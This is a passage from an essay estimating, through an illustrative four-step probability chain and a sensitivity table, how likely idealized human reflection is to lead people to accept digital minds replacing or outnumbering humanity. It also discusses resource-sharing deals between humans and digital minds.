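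People might also want to limit their own reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill think some would follow only a process that holds certain beliefs fixed, such as an overwhelming concern for biological humans. Others might find their idealized selves too alien to follow, an idea the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has explored at greater length. If idealization means reflecting in a way the person endorses, someone with a fixed concern for humans would never conclude that humanity should make way.

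Asking experts is unlikely to settle which procedure is right. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training contributes to it. But they disagree about what the expertise consists of.

### Putting numbers on the four steps

Each step in the prediction could fail, so it helps to put rough numbers on them. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates from the studies. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that reflection widens people's concern. If it does, there is a 0.5 chance that they go on to sum welfare. If they do that, there is a 0.5 chance that they accept that digital minds have, or would have, great welfare, and if so, a 0.3 chance that they accept human loss instead of sharing. The chance of all four is then:

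0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.045, or 4.5%

The next table changes one figure at a time and leaves the other three alone.

| Step | Starting figure | Result with a lower figure | Result with a higher figure | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern widens | 0.6 | 3.0% (at 0.4) | 6.8% (at 0.9) | Ethics professors, ethics classes, animals |
| People sum welfare | 0.5 | 1.8% (at 0.2) | 7.2% (at 0.8) | Surveys of philosophers, dilemmas, population choices |
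| They accept great digital welfare | 0.5 | 1.8% (at 0.2) | 8.1% (at 0.9) | Attitudes toward digital minds |
| They accept human loss | 0.3 | 0.8% (at 0.05) | 12.0% (at 0.8) | Almost none |

The figure for wider concern has the best support, but the experiments in which reasoning led people to favor humans over chimpanzees are a reason not to set it close to 1. The evidence on summing welfare is more mixed. Thinking hard moved people toward options with greater total welfare, but participants in the veil experiments sometimes preferred to protect the worst-off, and donors barely responded to how much good their money would do.

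The figure for digital welfare depends mostly on facts about machines, so the public's present doubts are a poor guide to it. It should be close to 1 if digital minds could have great welfare and idealized humans could know this, and close to 0 if consciousness requires a biological brain.

The last figure has the widest range because almost no direct evidence supports it. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts two attitudes that people already hold. On the "humanity forever" view, a future run by AI successors might seem empty of what people care about today, even if those successors had reflected a great deal on morality. On the "worthy successor" view, a great future has to be radically different from humanity, perhaps even in who lives in it. Nobody has measured how common these views are among people who have thought about the question for years, or which view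 people would move toward with further thought.

Each figure should be estimated as if the earlier steps have already happened. Most people would probably be horrified by the idea of replacing humanity, but the 0.3 applies only to people who sum welfare and believe that digital minds would have a great deal of it, and they should be much more open to the idea. Forgetting this would make the last figure too low. The dependence can also lower a figure, since wider concern may make summing less likely, as the research on animals suggested.

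In this example, the first three steps together have a 15% chance. That includes a 10.5% chance that people would accept the case for digital minds but still keep something for humans, more than twice the 4.5% chance that they would give up everything.

People could also favor digital minds without taking all of these steps. Shulman and Bostrom argue that most reasonable moral views, not just utilitarian ones, would give such minds strong claims to public aid and scarce resources. They imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year. Someone who thinks scarce aid should go where it helps most might then give it to the digital minds, even if she would never let humanity die out. So the 4.5% isn't the chance that idealized humans would give digital minds most of the resources.

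It is also unclear whether the 4.5% chance should apply to everyone together or to each person separately. Suppose we idealize 1,000 people. If reflection leads them all to the same conclusion, there is a 4.5% chance that all 1,000 accept the loss of humanity and a 95.5% chance that none do. If they reach their conclusions independently, each with a 4.5% chance of accepting it, about 45 will.

In that second case, the outcome would depend on how the groups dealt with each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a trade in which people with common-sense values keep the Milky Way and a minority of total utilitarians gets all the other galaxies. Both sides could be almost completely satisfied, and digital minds might end up with nearly everything, even though only 45 people in 1,000 had wanted humanity to disappear. Such a deal would be harder to reach if the majority also wanted as many galaxies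 as possible.
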